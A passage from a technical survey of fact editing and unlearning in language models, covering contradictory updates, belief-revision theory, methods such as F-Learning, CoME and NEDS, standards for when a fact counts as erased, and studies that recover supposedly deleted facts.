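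One study tested both ordinary fine-tuning and updating only selected neurons. Here, "neurons" includes outputs of the attention matrices as well as feed-forward neurons. One method selected rarely used neurons, defined as those whose gradients had a low total over earlier training. Other methods selected heavily used neurons, or neurons with large gradients on the facts to be learned.

Learning new facts did little harm to old ones, and the model still got about 93% of the original facts right after ordinary fine-tuning. Updating only rarely used neurons, up to 20,000 of them, kept that figure above 98%, but the model learned the new facts less efficiently. A better compromise was to update neurons that had large gradients on the new facts but had not been heavily used before.

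Contradictory updates did much more damage. This table gives the percentage of original facts that GPT-2 small still answered correctly, followed by the percentage of contradictory statements that it learned:

| Method | 10 contradictions | 100 contradictions | 1,000 contradictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 10.7 / 100 | 23.8 / 99.8 | 18.2 / 99.1 |
| 8,000 neurons with large gradients on the new statements | 59.6 / 98.8 | 54.2 / 96.9 | 19.9 / 99.6 |
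| The same, but avoiding heavily used neurons | 63.8 / 96.4 | 53.1 / 76.0 | 24.0 / 99.3 |
| 8,000 rarely used neurons | 90.9 / 2.0 | 43.3 / 5.9 | 21.8 / 28.3 |
| ROME | 89.1 / 24.0 | 43.1 / 30.0 | 15.2 / 16.0 |
| MEMIT | 96.2 / 0.0 | 97.6 / 0.4 | 60.5 / 19.8 |

Clemente and colleagues summarise their results as a fall in retention of the original facts to below 60%, even with 10 to 100 contradictions, but their detailed results are more mixed. With some methods, the model kept over 60% of the original facts after ten contradictions. With MEMIT, it kept nearly all of them but learned almost nothing new. When 20,000 randomly chosen neurons were updated, the model learned 94% of ten contradictory statements and kept 69% of the original facts, which is still a severe loss for ten small updates.

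They found the same tendency in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. GPT-2 XL lost many original facts even when training updated too few neurons for it to learn the contradictory statements. Ordinary fine-tuning needed twice as many passes over the data for contradictory updates as for non-contradictory ones, but longer training probably doesn't fully explain the damage. LoRA also caused much more damage when the updates were contradictory, even with the same settings for both kinds of update.

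Contradiction may still not be the only cause of the damage. Under ordinary fine-tuning, ten contradictions destroyed more of the original facts than 1,000 did, which would be strange if the damage depended only on the number of contradictions. Repeatedly training a small model on ten sentences may itself be harmful. Clemente and colleagues varied the number of facts only for contradictory updates, so their experiments do not show what ten new facts that contradicted nothing would have done.

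The original 2,000 facts were also added recently by fine-tuning, and such facts may be easier to lose than those learned in pre-training. All three models are old, and GPT-2 small has only about 124 million weights. Results from larger models are also inconclusive, because 2,000 facts are a tiny part of the facts they store and damage to the rest could go unnoticed. Clemente and colleagues call GPT-2 XL's apparent robustness to new facts "deceptive" for this reason.

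Other studies suggest the contrast is less absolute. In the replication by Suresh and Hariharan, Llama 3 8B still passed most tests on neighbouring subjects after 2,000 replacements with AlphaEdit, whereas the twenty invented facts that O'Neill and colleagues added to Qwen3 clearly lowered its accuracy on unrelated questions. Contradictions probably do more harm than new facts under similar conditions, which would make sense if they change directions the model already uses. The size of the difference depends heavily on the method.

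If contradictory updates are riskier, it would help to recognise them before training. Clemente and colleagues trained simple classifiers to label statements as familiar, new or contradictory. The classifiers used summary statistics of GPT-2 small's internal activations and gradients for each statement, such as the average and range in each layer. They were about 95% accurate with the original model and over 99% accurate when the familiar facts came from fine-tuning. Classifiers that used only features of the model's output probabilities were about 98% accurate in both cases.

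An editor could in principle use such a classifier to distinguish insertions from modifications. But this test was probably too easy. Another language model had written the new facts by replacing real names with imaginary ones, such as the "Floating Academia of Zephyria", so a classifier could succeed by spotting unfamiliar names. A new fact about a well-known person would be harder to recognise. The test also treated contradiction as either present or absent, although a model may hold the old answer only weakly.

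Clemente and colleagues suggest that models should handle contradictions as people handled Pluto's reclassification, by keeping the old statement and adding context about when it applied. They did not build a method for this. Others have proposed erasing the old fact before adding the new one.

*Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines which unrelated facts more recent models get wrong after an edit. The researchers built a network of 432,562 facts from Wikipedia, in which two facts are neighbours if they share a subject or object. They used LoRA to replace selected facts in three Qwen models, with 2, 9 and 27 billion weights, and in Gemma 4 with 31 billion. A typical edit changed the capital of France to Lyon. For each edited fact, the training data contained 150 questions about the new answer, plus 500 on other matters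 to limit side effects.

They then asked about facts up to five links away that the model had previously gotten right. Across about 139,000 tests, roughly 36% of the answers became wrong. Similar names explained few of these errors. When the edited and affected entities had almost identical names, 64% of the answers became wrong, but such pairs made up less than 1% of the tests.

In all four models, facts with popular objects were more likely to become wrong after a nearby edit. Zhang and colleagues measure popularity by how many facts in the network have the same object, so a fact whose object is "France" would count as more popular than one whose object is a small village. Editing popular facts also tended to cause more errors elsewhere, most clearly in the Qwen model with 9 billion weights.

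This is surprising, because models usually learn rare facts less easily. One possible explanation is that popular answers are also common guesses. A model that often answers "France" when unsure will sometimes be right by luck, and a small change in its weights could make it guess differently. Updates to highly connected entities may also disturb more of the model's recall. Zhang and colleagues report that such updates changed attention more strongly when the model processed neighbouring facts.

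The experiment only replaced facts with false ones, so it does not show whether adding a fact would cause fewer errors. Zhang and colleagues also added a constraint that keeps the model's original behaviour on a small set of popular facts during an update. They report that this reduced forgetting more than protecting facts similar to the edited one or facts chosen without regard to popularity.

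## Whether replacing a fact amounts to erasing it and then adding another

Language models learn facts that contradict what they already learned more slowly than new ones, and the old answer often remains after the edit. An obvious remedy is to erase the old fact first, then add the new one as if the model had never known an answer. If this worked in general, modification would be an erasure followed by an insertion, leaving two basic operations instead of three.

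Suppose a model consistently names Frankfurt as the capital of Germany, and someone wants it to name Berlin. The argument for two operations has three premises:

- Before the edit, the model holds the fact that Frankfurt is the capital.
- Erasure leaves the model holding no fact about which city is the capital.
- Adding Berlin then works as it would for any fact the model had never learned.

With k for the old fact and k′ for the new one, the claim is

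F(θ, {k} → {k′}) = F(F(θ, {k} → {∅}), {∅} → {k′})

The equation holds only if ∅ stands for the same state after the erasure as before an ordinary insertion. Before an ordinary insertion, the model usually favors some answer only weakly. After an erasure with a refusal target, it may confidently answer "I don't know". Adding "Berlin" would then be another replacement, because it has to displace that answer.

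### The Levi identity

The argument is older than language models. Philosophers and computer scientists who study belief revision ask how a rational agent should change its beliefs in response to new information. In the standard theory, which Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published in 1985, an agent's beliefs are a set of sentences, K. Contraction, K ÷ p, removes the sentence p. Expansion, K + p, adds p and whatever follows from it. Revision, K * p, adds p and removes other sentences if necessary to keep the set consistent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) gives the usual definition of revision, known as the Levi identity after the philosopher Isaac Levi:

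K * p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p

Here ¬p is the negation of p. To come to believe that Berlin is the capital, the agent first gives up the belief that Berlin is not the capital, and then adds the new belief. "Frankfurt is the capital" rules out Berlin only together with the belief that Germany has a single capital, so the agent must also choose which of the two to give up. If the new sentence contradicts none of the agent's beliefs, as when someone learns of a second sibling, the agent removes nothing, and revision reduces to expansion.

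In logic, however, replacement can also be treated as the basic operation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an operation that replaces one sentence with another, and defines removing a sentence as replacing it with a tautology, a sentence that is true no matter what. Erasure with a refusal target is similar, except that "I don't know" is not a tautology.

The classical theory assumes that beliefs are a set of sentences, each of which is either in the set or not and can be removed without affecting unrelated ones. A neural network does not meet this assumption. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) points out that the theory also treats belief as all or nothing and assumes that agents see every logical consequence of their beliefs. Language models express degrees of confidence and may reflect the beliefs of different authors in different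 contexts.

The difference matters most after the old fact is erased and before the new one is added. A set of sentences can leave the question open at that point, but a language model still assigns probabilities to possible answers, and it is often unclear which of them should gain the probability that "Frankfurt" loses. Hase and colleagues give the example of a British prime minister who no longer lives at 10 Downing Street. The prime minister could live in many other places, and there is little reason to prefer one.

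### Subtracting the old facts

Ni, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Forgetting before Learning*, tried the two-step route directly. Their method, F-Learning, is based on task arithmetic, which treats the weight change from fine-tuning as a vector that can be added or subtracted. They first fine-tune the model on the old facts and record how the weights change:

Δ = FT(θ, old facts) − θ

Here θ stands for the original weights and FT for fine-tuning. This extra training makes the old answers more probable, so moving the weights in the opposite direction should make them less probable. F-Learning therefore returns to the original weights, subtracts a fraction λ of the change, and trains the result on the new facts:

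θ′ = θ − λΔ

θ* = FT(θ′, new facts)

For example, if fine-tuning on the old facts raises one weight from 2.0 to 2.3, then Δ is 0.3 for that weight. With λ = 0.3, training on the new facts starts from 1.91 instead of 2.0.

They compared this with fine-tuning on the new facts alone. The table shows edit success on the original wording, in percent, for models with about 7 billion weights. For the last column, they used LoRA to find the change to subtract, then trained all the weights on the new facts.

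| Model and dataset | Direct fine-tuning | F-Learning | F-Learning, subtraction with LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, ZsRE | 81.0 | 84.7 | 82.4 |
| Llama, ZsRE | 70.5 | 83.1 | 75.2 |
| BLOOM, ZsRE | 44.6 | 44.8 | 44.7 |
| Llama 2, CounterFact | 66.0 | 69.5 | 78.7 |
| Llama, CounterFact | 32.1 | 56.4 | 32.4 |

Subtracting the old facts first always raised the score, by anywhere from almost nothing to 24 points. Locality was mostly similar or better. The scores are probably not percentages of fully correct answers, since Llama 2 scored 43.7% on the new ZsRE answers before it had learned them.

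Ni and colleagues warn that forgetting makes sense only if the model has learned the old facts, and may otherwise damage its normal knowledge. This is because F-Learning fine-tunes the model on the old fact and subtracts part of the resulting weight change, even if the model never held that fact. Fine-tuning on an unfamiliar fact still changes the weights, probably by more than fine-tuning on a familiar one. In belief revision theory, by contrast, removing a sentence that the agent does not believe changes nothing.

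Before the experiment, the researchers trained the models on the old facts three times. This ensured that the models held those facts, as the argument's first premise requires, but facts learned this way may be easier to dislodge than facts learned in pre-training.

The experiment supports the premise about erasure less strongly. With full fine-tuning, the chosen values of λ were between 0.05 and 0.3, so F-Learning subtracted only a small part of the change. Subtracting the change from full fine-tuning sometimes destroyed the model's core functions. Lower values of λ also weakened the old facts less, so the best updates probably started from models that still held many of them.

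In individual examples, the model also learned the new answer even though the subtraction had not clearly left it without one. When asked which family the lichen group Ramalinaceae belongs to, Llama 2 gave the old answer, "Ramales", both before and after the subtraction, but it still learned the new one. When asked who created the album *Call the Doctor*, it answered "Riders in the Sky" before the subtraction and "Doctor Who", which is also wrong, afterward. It then learned the requested answer, "The X-Files".

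The subtraction probably helps by narrowing the gap in probability between the old and new answers. In Zhao and Zhu's formula, an update needs fewer steps when this gap is smaller, so the same amount of training on the new facts should get further. This would also explain why subtraction with LoRA could help even though it changed only attention weights and not the feed-forward layers. The subtraction would only need to weaken the old answer without erasing it.

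### Removing the old answer during the edit

Jung, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *CoME*, retested F-Learning with 10,000 edits and found smaller gains. On CounterFact, edit success rose from 29.0% to 30.5% for GPT-J and from 20.0% to 25.0% for Llama 3. MEMIT reached 98.9% on GPT-J and 94.9% on Llama 3. On ZsRE, F-Learning raised edit success from 52.2% to 58.8% for GPT-J and from 61.5% to 64.1% for Llama 3. The paper does not describe training the models on the old facts beforehand. If the models had not learned many of those facts well, F-Learning would have had less to remove.

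They also argue that the gap between forgetting and learning can distort other knowledge, and propose doing both at once. Alongside MEMIT's change δ to the internal state, which produces the new answer, CoME searches for a change δ′ that would strengthen the old one, and subtracts part of it from the target state. It does not subtract the component that the two changes have in common, δ″, because this may contain what the model needs to answer the question at all. If *z* is the state that MEMIT aims for, CoME aims for

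*z*′ = *z* − α(δ′ − δ″)

where α sets the strength of the removal. To limit damage to other facts, CoME applies the subtraction only to the 20% of components where it is largest.

With MEMIT on CounterFact, removing the old answer raised edit success on paraphrases from 88.6% to 91.1% for GPT-J and from 90.5% to 91.3% for Llama 3, while locality fell by about half a point. On ZsRE, edit success for Llama 3 fell from 65.5% to 64.5%. So removing the old answer helps little when the editing method already produces the new one reliably.

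The need to protect δ″ is a problem for the premise about insertion. Erasing Frankfurt could also weaken the model's general ability to name capitals, which would make Berlin harder to add than an ordinary unknown fact. Neither Ni and colleagues nor Jung and colleagues compared adding a fact after an erasure with adding it to a model that had never held the old fact, so they did not test this premise directly.

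Erasing and adding can also interfere with each other. In *Resolving Editing-Unlearning Conflicts*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model on TOFU, a dataset about invented authors, to learn some facts and unlearn others at the same time. In most training steps, the gradients of the two objectives pointed in opposing directions, so a small step that improved one would usually worsen the other. This happened more often when the two sets of facts were more alike. Learning new facts after an erasure could therefore restore some of the erased ones.

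Zhang and colleagues also prove that such conflicts must occur when the two datasets are similar enough. But the theorem has little bearing on a pure replacement, because similarity is measured over question-answer pairs, and two pairs with the same question but different answers count as having no overlap.

### What comes back when a false fact is removed

In *RESTOR*, Rezaei, Chandu and colleagues (2024) showed what can remain after a fact is erased. They started with Llama 3 8B, which correctly answered 65.8% of questions about 50 well-known people. They then trained it on about 3,000 passages containing false facts about those people, such as that Nelson Mandela was born in the United States. Each false fact appeared about 60 times. Finally, they applied unlearning methods to the same passages, without showing the model the true facts again.

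False facts alone lowered accuracy only to 61.5%. Mixing them with correct facts about unrelated things, such as countries and buildings, lowered it to as little as 44.5%.

They tested gradient ascent and two other unlearning methods. The KL method pushes the model's predictions on the false passages as far as possible from what they were before unlearning. Negative preference optimization, or NPO, makes the passages less probable, as gradient ascent does, but minimises a different loss for each token:

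(2/β) log(1 + (P_new / P_old)^β)

P_old is the token's probability before unlearning, P_new is its current probability, and β is a positive constant. As P_new falls far below P_old, the loss approaches zero and training lowers the probability less and less, whereas gradient ascent has no such limit.

The table shows the results for one mixture of false and unrelated facts, which had lowered accuracy to 45.7%. The last three columns cover only the questions that the model answered correctly before learning the false facts and incorrectly afterwards.

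| Method | Accuracy after unlearning | True answer returned | Another wrong answer | False answer stayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 35.3% | 21.3% | 66.3% | 12.4% |
| KL | 42.0% | 39.2% | 49.7% | 11.1% |
| NPO | 63.4% | 73.4% | 20.2% | 6.4% |

Removing a false fact can therefore bring back the true one, but this depends on the method. NPO restored accuracy to between 62.8% and 64.9% for every mixture. Gradient ascent usually removed the false answer too, but it moved probability to other plausible answers and made the model less accurate overall. When the unlearning text contained only the false facts, the KL method worked much better, reaching 57.7% for the mixture in the table, and gradient ascent improved to 47.5%.

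The true answer was more likely to return for relations that the original model usually got right, such as a person's citizenship. For harder relations, such as cause of death, the model more often gave a new wrong answer.

These results are evidence against the premise that erasing a fact leaves the model without an answer. Suppose a model first learned that Barack Obama was president and later learned that Donald Trump was. Erasing the later fact might bring back "Barack Obama". In that case, adding Joe Biden would still require overriding an old answer, Obama instead of Trump.

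RESTOR may be an unusually favourable case for recovery. Rezaei and colleagues added the false facts with LoRA, which left the original weights unchanged, and the unlearning methods also adjusted LoRA weights. The original weights still held the true facts, so discarding the LoRA weights would have restored those facts exactly. The researchers also used 100 of the true facts to choose the settings for each method, which someone without the right answers could not do. The training on false facts mostly affected whole relations, so some of the recovery may come from undoing a general tendency to answer wrongly.

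Recovery failed almost completely when the damage was less specific. In another test, the researchers replaced common names in ordinary Wikipedia passages with the names of five of the people, then trained the model on the many different false statements this produced. Accuracy on questions about these five people fell from 67.3% to 30.9%, and none of the three methods raised it above 32.4%.

### When erasing first still helps

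The premise about erasure fails. Current methods may leave the old answer in place, bring back an earlier one or produce a new wrong one, and using a refusal as the target adds the refusal as a new answer. The premise about insertion then does not apply, because the model is not equivalent to one that never learned the fact. Replacement might still amount to erasure followed by insertion if the erasure were ideal, but that is not what happens when people edit today's models.

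As a training technique, erasing the old answer before adding the new one is most promising when the model firmly holds the old answer and is edited by fine-tuning. A small subtraction can then make the new answer easier to learn, provided that it removes little else. MEMIT benefits less from erasing first. If the model does not hold the old answer, erasing first risks harm for no benefit.

If a model learned the unwanted answer late in training, and it displaced a correct one, erasing it may be enough to restore the correct answer. In RESTOR, NPO often did this without any insertion. If the correct answer does not return, someone who already knows it can insert it directly.

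Erasing a fact and then adding another also suits corrections better than changes in the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly separates revision from updating, in which the world has changed. If a model wrongly names Frankfurt as the capital of Germany, nothing is lost by erasing that answer. But if someone erased Trump's first presidency before adding Biden's, they would have to teach the model about Trump's again.

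## What it takes for a fact to count as erased

Before anyone can say whether an erasure has worked, someone has to decide what a model without the fact should output. Researchers have used at least five standards for this state, written ∅ in the definition of erasure:

| Standard | What must be true after the erasure |
|---|---|
| Improbability | The model gives the old answer a probability close to zero |
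| Refusal | The model replies "I don't know" or something similar |
| Maximum uncertainty | The model gives every candidate answer the same probability |
| Never taught | The model gives each answer the probability it would have had if training had left the fact out |
| Non-recovery | Nobody can obtain the old answer from the model, even by rewording questions or inspecting the weights |

A tester can check improbability, refusal and maximum uncertainty from the model's output on a set of questions. The never-taught standard requires a retrained reference model, which is usually too expensive to produce. Non-recovery requires every possible attempt to recover the fact to fail, so no test can fully confirm it, although one successful attempt shows that the fact is recoverable.

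### An example with four birthplaces

Suppose Anna Reed, an invented person, was born in Leeds, and a model gives probability to only four cities when someone asks for her birthplace. The last column of the table shows the share of probability that would have to move between cities to match the model that was never taught this fact.

| Model | Leeds | York | Hull | Bath | Distance from never taught |
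|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the erasure | 0.91 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.51 |
| Never taught | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Old answer suppressed | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| Maximum uncertainty | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

The never-taught model still gives Leeds the highest probability. Leeds is the largest of the four cities, and other facts about Reed, such as where she went to school, may also point to it. A tester who checked only the most likely city would wrongly conclude that this model held the fact.

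Suppressing the old answer pushes its probability too low. A model that had never learned Reed's birthplace would not give Leeds an unusually low probability, so anyone who knows the four candidates and sees the suppressed model's probabilities can work out that Leeds was the answer. Suppression also brings the model only slightly closer to one that was never taught the fact.

Maximum uncertainty doesn't single out Leeds, but it discards what the model could reasonably guess from other facts. It also conflicts with improbability here, because Leeds keeps a probability of 0.25. With 20,000 candidates, each would have a probability of 0.00005, so the model would meet both standards. The conflict is worst for questions with few possible answers.

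We can't tell from a refusal how the model ranks the possible answers. Suppose the model replies "I don't know" with a probability of 0.98, which leaves 0.02 for the four cities. If Leeds gets 0.0182 and the others get 0.0006 each, Leeds still has 91% of the probability that goes to cities, the same share as before the erasure. If the four cities instead get 0.008, 0.006, 0.004 and 0.002, the ranking matches that of the model that was never taught the fact. In both cases the model refuses equally often and is unlikely to answer Leeds.

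A test of whether a fact can be recovered should also measure how much easier the erased model makes the search than a model that never learned the fact does. With a single guess, someone using the never-taught model would name Leeds, and with four guesses anyone would get the answer right without a model.

### Lowering the probability of the true answer

In their comparison of causal tracing and editing, Hase and colleagues define fact erasure by improbability. The editor minimises the probability of the true answer and specifies no replacement. They set this beside four other editing problems, all of which can start from a prompt such as "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in":

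| Problem | What the edit tries to do |
|---|---|
| Error injection | Make "Sweden" more probable |
| Tracing reversal | Make the model give the answer it gives when noise hides the subject |
| Fact erasure | Make "Spain" less probable |
| Fact amplification | Make "Spain" more probable |
| Fact forcing | Make "Spain" more probable even when noise hides the subject |

Tracing reversal arguably comes closer to the never-taught standard than fact erasure does. Its target is the answer GPT-J gives when noise hides the subject, which is roughly a guess made without the fact. The match is imperfect because the noise also hides everything else the model has learned about the subject. For Anna Reed, it would hide not only her birthplace but also her school, which is a clue to her birthplace.

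The experiment covered 652 facts, but the erasure part used only the 489 whose true answer had a probability of at least 0.02. GPT-J counted as knowing a fact if the right answer appeared anywhere in the first 36 tokens it generated, so some answers were improbable as the next word even before the edit.

Hase and colleagues tested whether causal tracing could predict how well an erasure at a given layer would work. The choice of layer alone explained 64 to 93% of the variance in success, depending on the editing method. Adding the tracing results raised this by at most 0.3 percentage points. Across the five editing problems they tested, the largest gain was 3.2 points, for fact forcing.

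The location of a fact presumably matters most when the aim is to delete it. Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit to one layer can override information that builds up in others, so a low probability for the fact after an edit is weak evidence that nobody can recover it.

The measure of success also favours suppression. It is the fall in the true answer's probability as a share of the largest possible fall:

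1 − P(after) / P(before)

In the birthplace example, the suppressed model would score 100%, the model with maximum uncertainty 73%, and the never-taught model 56%. An editor who maximises this score therefore moves the model beyond the never-taught state and towards the suppressed one, where someone can work out the birthplace by elimination.

### Recovering deleted facts from GPT-J

*Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?* (Patil, Hase and Bansal, 2023) was an early attempt to measure non-recovery. It counts a deletion as incomplete if the old answer is among a small number of candidates, usually 20, that someone extracts from the model. A list can do as much harm as a single answer, because someone could try 20 passwords or harass a person at 20 possible email addresses. A person who had asked for their work address to be deleted would also have reason to complain if the model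 reliably produced it in a list of 20.

They deleted 587 CounterFact facts and 454 ZsRE facts from GPT-J, one at a time. Before the deletions, GPT-J had answered correctly for every fact, and each answer was a single token. The table shows the results for ROME on CounterFact with different objectives. For recovery with access to the weights, it gives the higher of two test results.

| Objective of the deletion | Recovered with the weights | Recovered from answers alone | Accuracy lost on neighbouring facts |
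|---|---|---|---|
| Reply "dummy" | 37.7% | 29.0% | 3.8 points |
| Reply "I don't know" | 55.9% | 32.8% | 3.2 points |
| Give a false answer | 99.8% | 20.1% | 9.6 points |
| Make the old answer improbable | 25.4% | 22.8% | 8.7 points |
| Keep the old answer out of the top candidates in several layers | 20.3% | 27.8% | 6.4 points |
| Maximum uncertainty in several layers | 2.4% | 27.9% | 6.3 points |

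The best-known recovery rates for the old answer, 38% with access to the weights and 29% without, come from training GPT-J to reply with the meaningless word "dummy". All the objectives in the table scored between 98.7 and 99.8% on the usual measure of edit success, so the differences in recovery could not have shown up there. Even with one candidate instead of 20, the old answer came out in 18% of cases.

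Teaching the model to refuse erased facts less effectively than teaching it to give a meaningless reply. After GPT-J learned to say "I don't know", the old answer was still recoverable from its weights for more than half of the facts. Traces of the answer often remained in intermediate layers even though the final output gave it almost no probability. In the same way, the model that refuses to name Reed's birthplace still ranks Leeds far above the other cities.

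The objective that maximised uncertainty cut the share of facts recoverable using the weights to 2.4%, but 28% could still be recovered from the model's answers alone. Making the model uncertain about one wording of a question doesn't necessarily make it uncertain about others. Anyone who has the weights can also ask the model questions, so they could recover at least 28% of the facts.

Patil and colleagues also included reworded questions when deleting a fact. This worked for those wordings but not for new ones, and the recovery rate from answers alone stayed at 29%. Stronger edits lowered that rate but also reduced accuracy by 27.8 points on neighbouring facts, which have the same answer as the deleted fact.

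The reduction to 2.4% came with a loss of 6.3 points on neighbouring facts. That is less than the 8.7 points lost by making the old answer improbable, but more than the 3.8 points lost with the "dummy" reply. The reduction was described as causing no further damage to the model's knowledge, which is true only in the first comparison.

The improvement also depended on the editing method and the model. With MEMIT, maximising uncertainty still left 39% of the CounterFact facts recoverable with the weights and 51% from answers alone. In the 7-billion-weight Llama 2, ROME with the same objective reduced recovery with the weights to under 5%, but at least 51% of facts were recoverable from answers alone, whatever the objective. ROME was also less effective on this model and usually lowered its accuracy on neighbours by about 15 to 17 points.

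These rates are hard to translate into a risk for private data. The facts were public trivia, and the recovery measure doesn't subtract the answers that a model that was never taught them would also list. If the question is which continent a country is in, 20 candidates would cover every possible answer. A phone number has far more possibilities, so finding it among 20 candidates would be much stronger evidence that the model had stored it.

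Passing one recovery test is weak evidence that a method will pass others. Patil and colleagues designed an objective that keeps the old answer out of the top candidates. It reduced recovery to 4.4% on the test it was designed for, but only to 20.3% on another. A recovery rate is a lower bound on what a more capable or better-informed person could recover.

### Recovery from more recent models

Editing and unlearning leave similar traces in models newer than GPT-J and Llama 2. *The Tokens Remember* (Baser, Nawal and colleagues, September 2026) tested five editing methods and one unlearning method on five open-weight models with 8 to 13 billion weights each.

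A model normally receives a text as one fixed sequence of tokens, but other sequences can spell out the same text. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can choose which sequence it receives. On average, 38.6% of the alternative sequences for a question produced the answer the model gave before the change.

This is a share of encodings, not of facts, and the unedited models didn't always answer these encodings correctly either. In one case, 70.1% of the encodings produced the old answer before a MEMIT edit and 43.8% did afterwards, so the edit had a limited effect beyond the standard encoding.

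Recovery was more successful for individual facts. The old answer was the most frequent candidate for 60.9% of facts and among the five most frequent for 74.5%. Recovery didn't require the original model, which matters because a company that releases an edited model may never publish the earlier version.

The unlearning method, which identifies relevant neurons and then changes them, was no safer than the editors. After its edits, 27 to 59% of the alternative encodings recovered the old answer, depending on the model and dataset. AlphaEdit did best overall, with 20 to 47%. CoME, which subtracts the old answer while adding the new one, did only slightly better than MEMIT, averaging 37% on Llama 3 compared with MEMIT's 40%.

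Baser and colleagues define unlearning by the never-taught standard. A model should behave as if it had never trained on the fact, and nobody should be able to tell a forgotten fact from one that was never in the training data. Their test could often tell the two apart, identifying changed facts with an F1 score of 84.2%. F1 combines the share of changed facts that a test finds with the share of its positive results that are correct.

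An erasure can therefore reveal something even if the answer stays hidden. If a model behaves unusually when someone asks about Reed's birthplace, they learn that somebody probably wanted to change or remove the fact. A model that had never learned the fact would not behave this way.

The rates apply to models that people can run themselves, because a company that offers a model only through its own service can enforce the standard encoding. Most of the methods in the study replaced an answer instead of removing it, so the averages are better evidence about modification than about erasure. The study counted an edit as successful if the new answer was more probable than the old one, which is the more lenient test.

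Stronger changes are possible, but they affect more of the model. Fine-tuning suppressed the old answers more effectively across encodings, but its side effects on related facts were 5.2 times as large as those of the editing methods. Baser and colleagues also extended edits to encodings that had recovered the old answer. This prevented some of those recoveries but caused broader changes to neighbouring knowledge.

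### Facts that follow from other facts

Even if an edit removes a fact perfectly, the facts the model retains can still entail it, meaning that it must be true if they all are. Suppose a model loses every direct association between Anna Reed and Leeds, but retains the facts that she was born at St James's Hospital and that this hospital is in Leeds. Someone can ask for those two facts separately and infer that she was born in Leeds, even if the model never combines them itself.

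To prevent this, an editor has to remove at least one of the two facts. The hospital's location is useful to many people, so it makes more sense to remove the fact about Reed. The theory of belief revision likewise requires that when an agent gives up a belief, its remaining beliefs do not imply it, so the agent often has to give up another belief too.

The consequences of a fact can also reveal it. If the model still answers "West Yorkshire" when asked for the county where Reed was born, Leeds is the only one of the four candidates that fits, because York, Hull and Bath are in other counties. Without that list of candidates, the answer wouldn't be enough to identify Leeds, since West Yorkshire contains other towns.

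If training had left out only the sentences that name Reed's birthplace, the reference model could still have learned about the hospital and inferred Leeds. An erased model that makes the same inference meets the never-taught standard but fails non-recovery. A request to erase a fact should therefore specify whether it covers only direct statements of the fact or also other facts that imply it.

In *GONE* (March 2026), Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong built a test around such connections. The test represents knowledge as a graph, with people, places and works as points and the relations between them as links. They took facts from Wikidata, such as who directed a film, and trained models to unlearn them using only the direct question. They then also tested the models with paraphrases, reversed questions, and questions that take two or three steps, such as which country the film's director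 is a citizen of.

Their own method, NEDS, extends negative preference optimization (NPO). For each fact to forget, NEDS also trains the model to keep giving the right answers about ten related facts:

L = L(forget) + λ · L(neighbours)

Here L(forget) is smaller when the old answer is less probable, L(neighbours) is smaller when the related answers stay probable, and λ sets the balance between the two terms.

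The next table shows results for Llama 3 with 8 billion weights. The middle columns measure how much of the correct answer was missing from the model's replies, so higher numbers mean more forgetting. The last column measures how much of the correct answer appeared in its replies about facts it should keep.

| Method | Direct question | Paraphrase | Reversed question | Several steps | Retained facts |
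|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 7.4% | 10.6% | 9.6% | 11.2% | 72.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 23.5% | 27.9% | 23.6% | 15.5% | 74.6% |
| NPO | 63.5% | 59.5% | 20.9% | 40.6% | 93.8% |
| Instruction to refuse | 100% | 98.4% | 67.9% | 95.0% | 27.3% |
| NEDS | 100% | 100% | 72.5% | 100% | 69.8% |

After NPO, the model no longer answered most of the direct questions, but it still answered most of the reversed ones. A test with only direct questions and paraphrases would have overstated how much the model had forgotten. Dahal and colleagues also used AlphaEdit and WISE to erase facts, and both removed less than NPO on direct questions.

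The instruction to refuse was a sentence in the prompt telling the model that it did not know the answer. The model refused 71.5% of the time and also lost most of its answers about unrelated facts. Removing that sentence would undo the effect, even though the result looks like thorough erasure when measured by refusals.

NEDS appears to remove both the fact and its consequences, but the scores make this look more certain than it is. The model's replies no longer contained the old answers, but it still gave those answers an average probability of 0.786 on direct questions, down from 0.943. The measure is based on individual tokens, so a high average might partly reflect later tokens that are easy to predict, such as a director's surname once the first name is given.

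The probabilities also did not separate forgotten facts cleanly from retained ones. In randomly chosen pairs of one forgotten and one retained answer, the retained answer was more probable about 66% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. In a robustness test on the same model, NEDS had a forgetting score of only 6.2% on direct questions, compared with 100% in the main results. The two experiments may differ in some way, but the gap is large enough to make the perfect scores doubtful.

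Dahal and colleagues describe the desired state as one where a refusal is more probable than the old answer. But NEDS doesn't train the model to refuse, and the model never refused in their tests. It presumably gave other answers, which count as successes under the forgetting score whether they are reasonable guesses or nonsense.

The results with Mistral, a model with 7 billion weights, were less one-sided. NPO and NEDS both removed over 99% of the answers to direct and multi-step questions. But 58% of the correct answers to multi-step questions were already missing before any unlearning, so far fewer were left to remove. On reversed questions, 73% of the answers were missing after NPO, compared with 56% after NEDS.

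The test also covers only part of the problem of entailment. Most of its multi-step questions start from the erased fact and ask about a consequence, such as the director's citizenship. A model that has lost the director's name should fail that question without further change. The harder case is the hospital in Leeds, where other facts lead back to the erased one. Dahal and colleagues chose retained facts that don't lead to the erased answer within three links. This makes it easier to tell forgetting from general damage, but it doesn't test the conflict between keeping facts and preventing people from deriving the erased one from them.

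### The cost of removing more

The conflict is more visible in RWKU, a benchmark whose neighbouring questions are closely tied to the knowledge that the model should lose. Dahal and colleagues report these scores for Llama 3, where a lower score on target questions means more forgetting:

| Method | Target questions | Neighbouring questions |
|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 79.6 | 90.7 |
| Gradient ascent | 61.3 | 85.3 |
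| NPO | 69.7 | 86.7 |
| NEDS | 50.9 | 57.7 |

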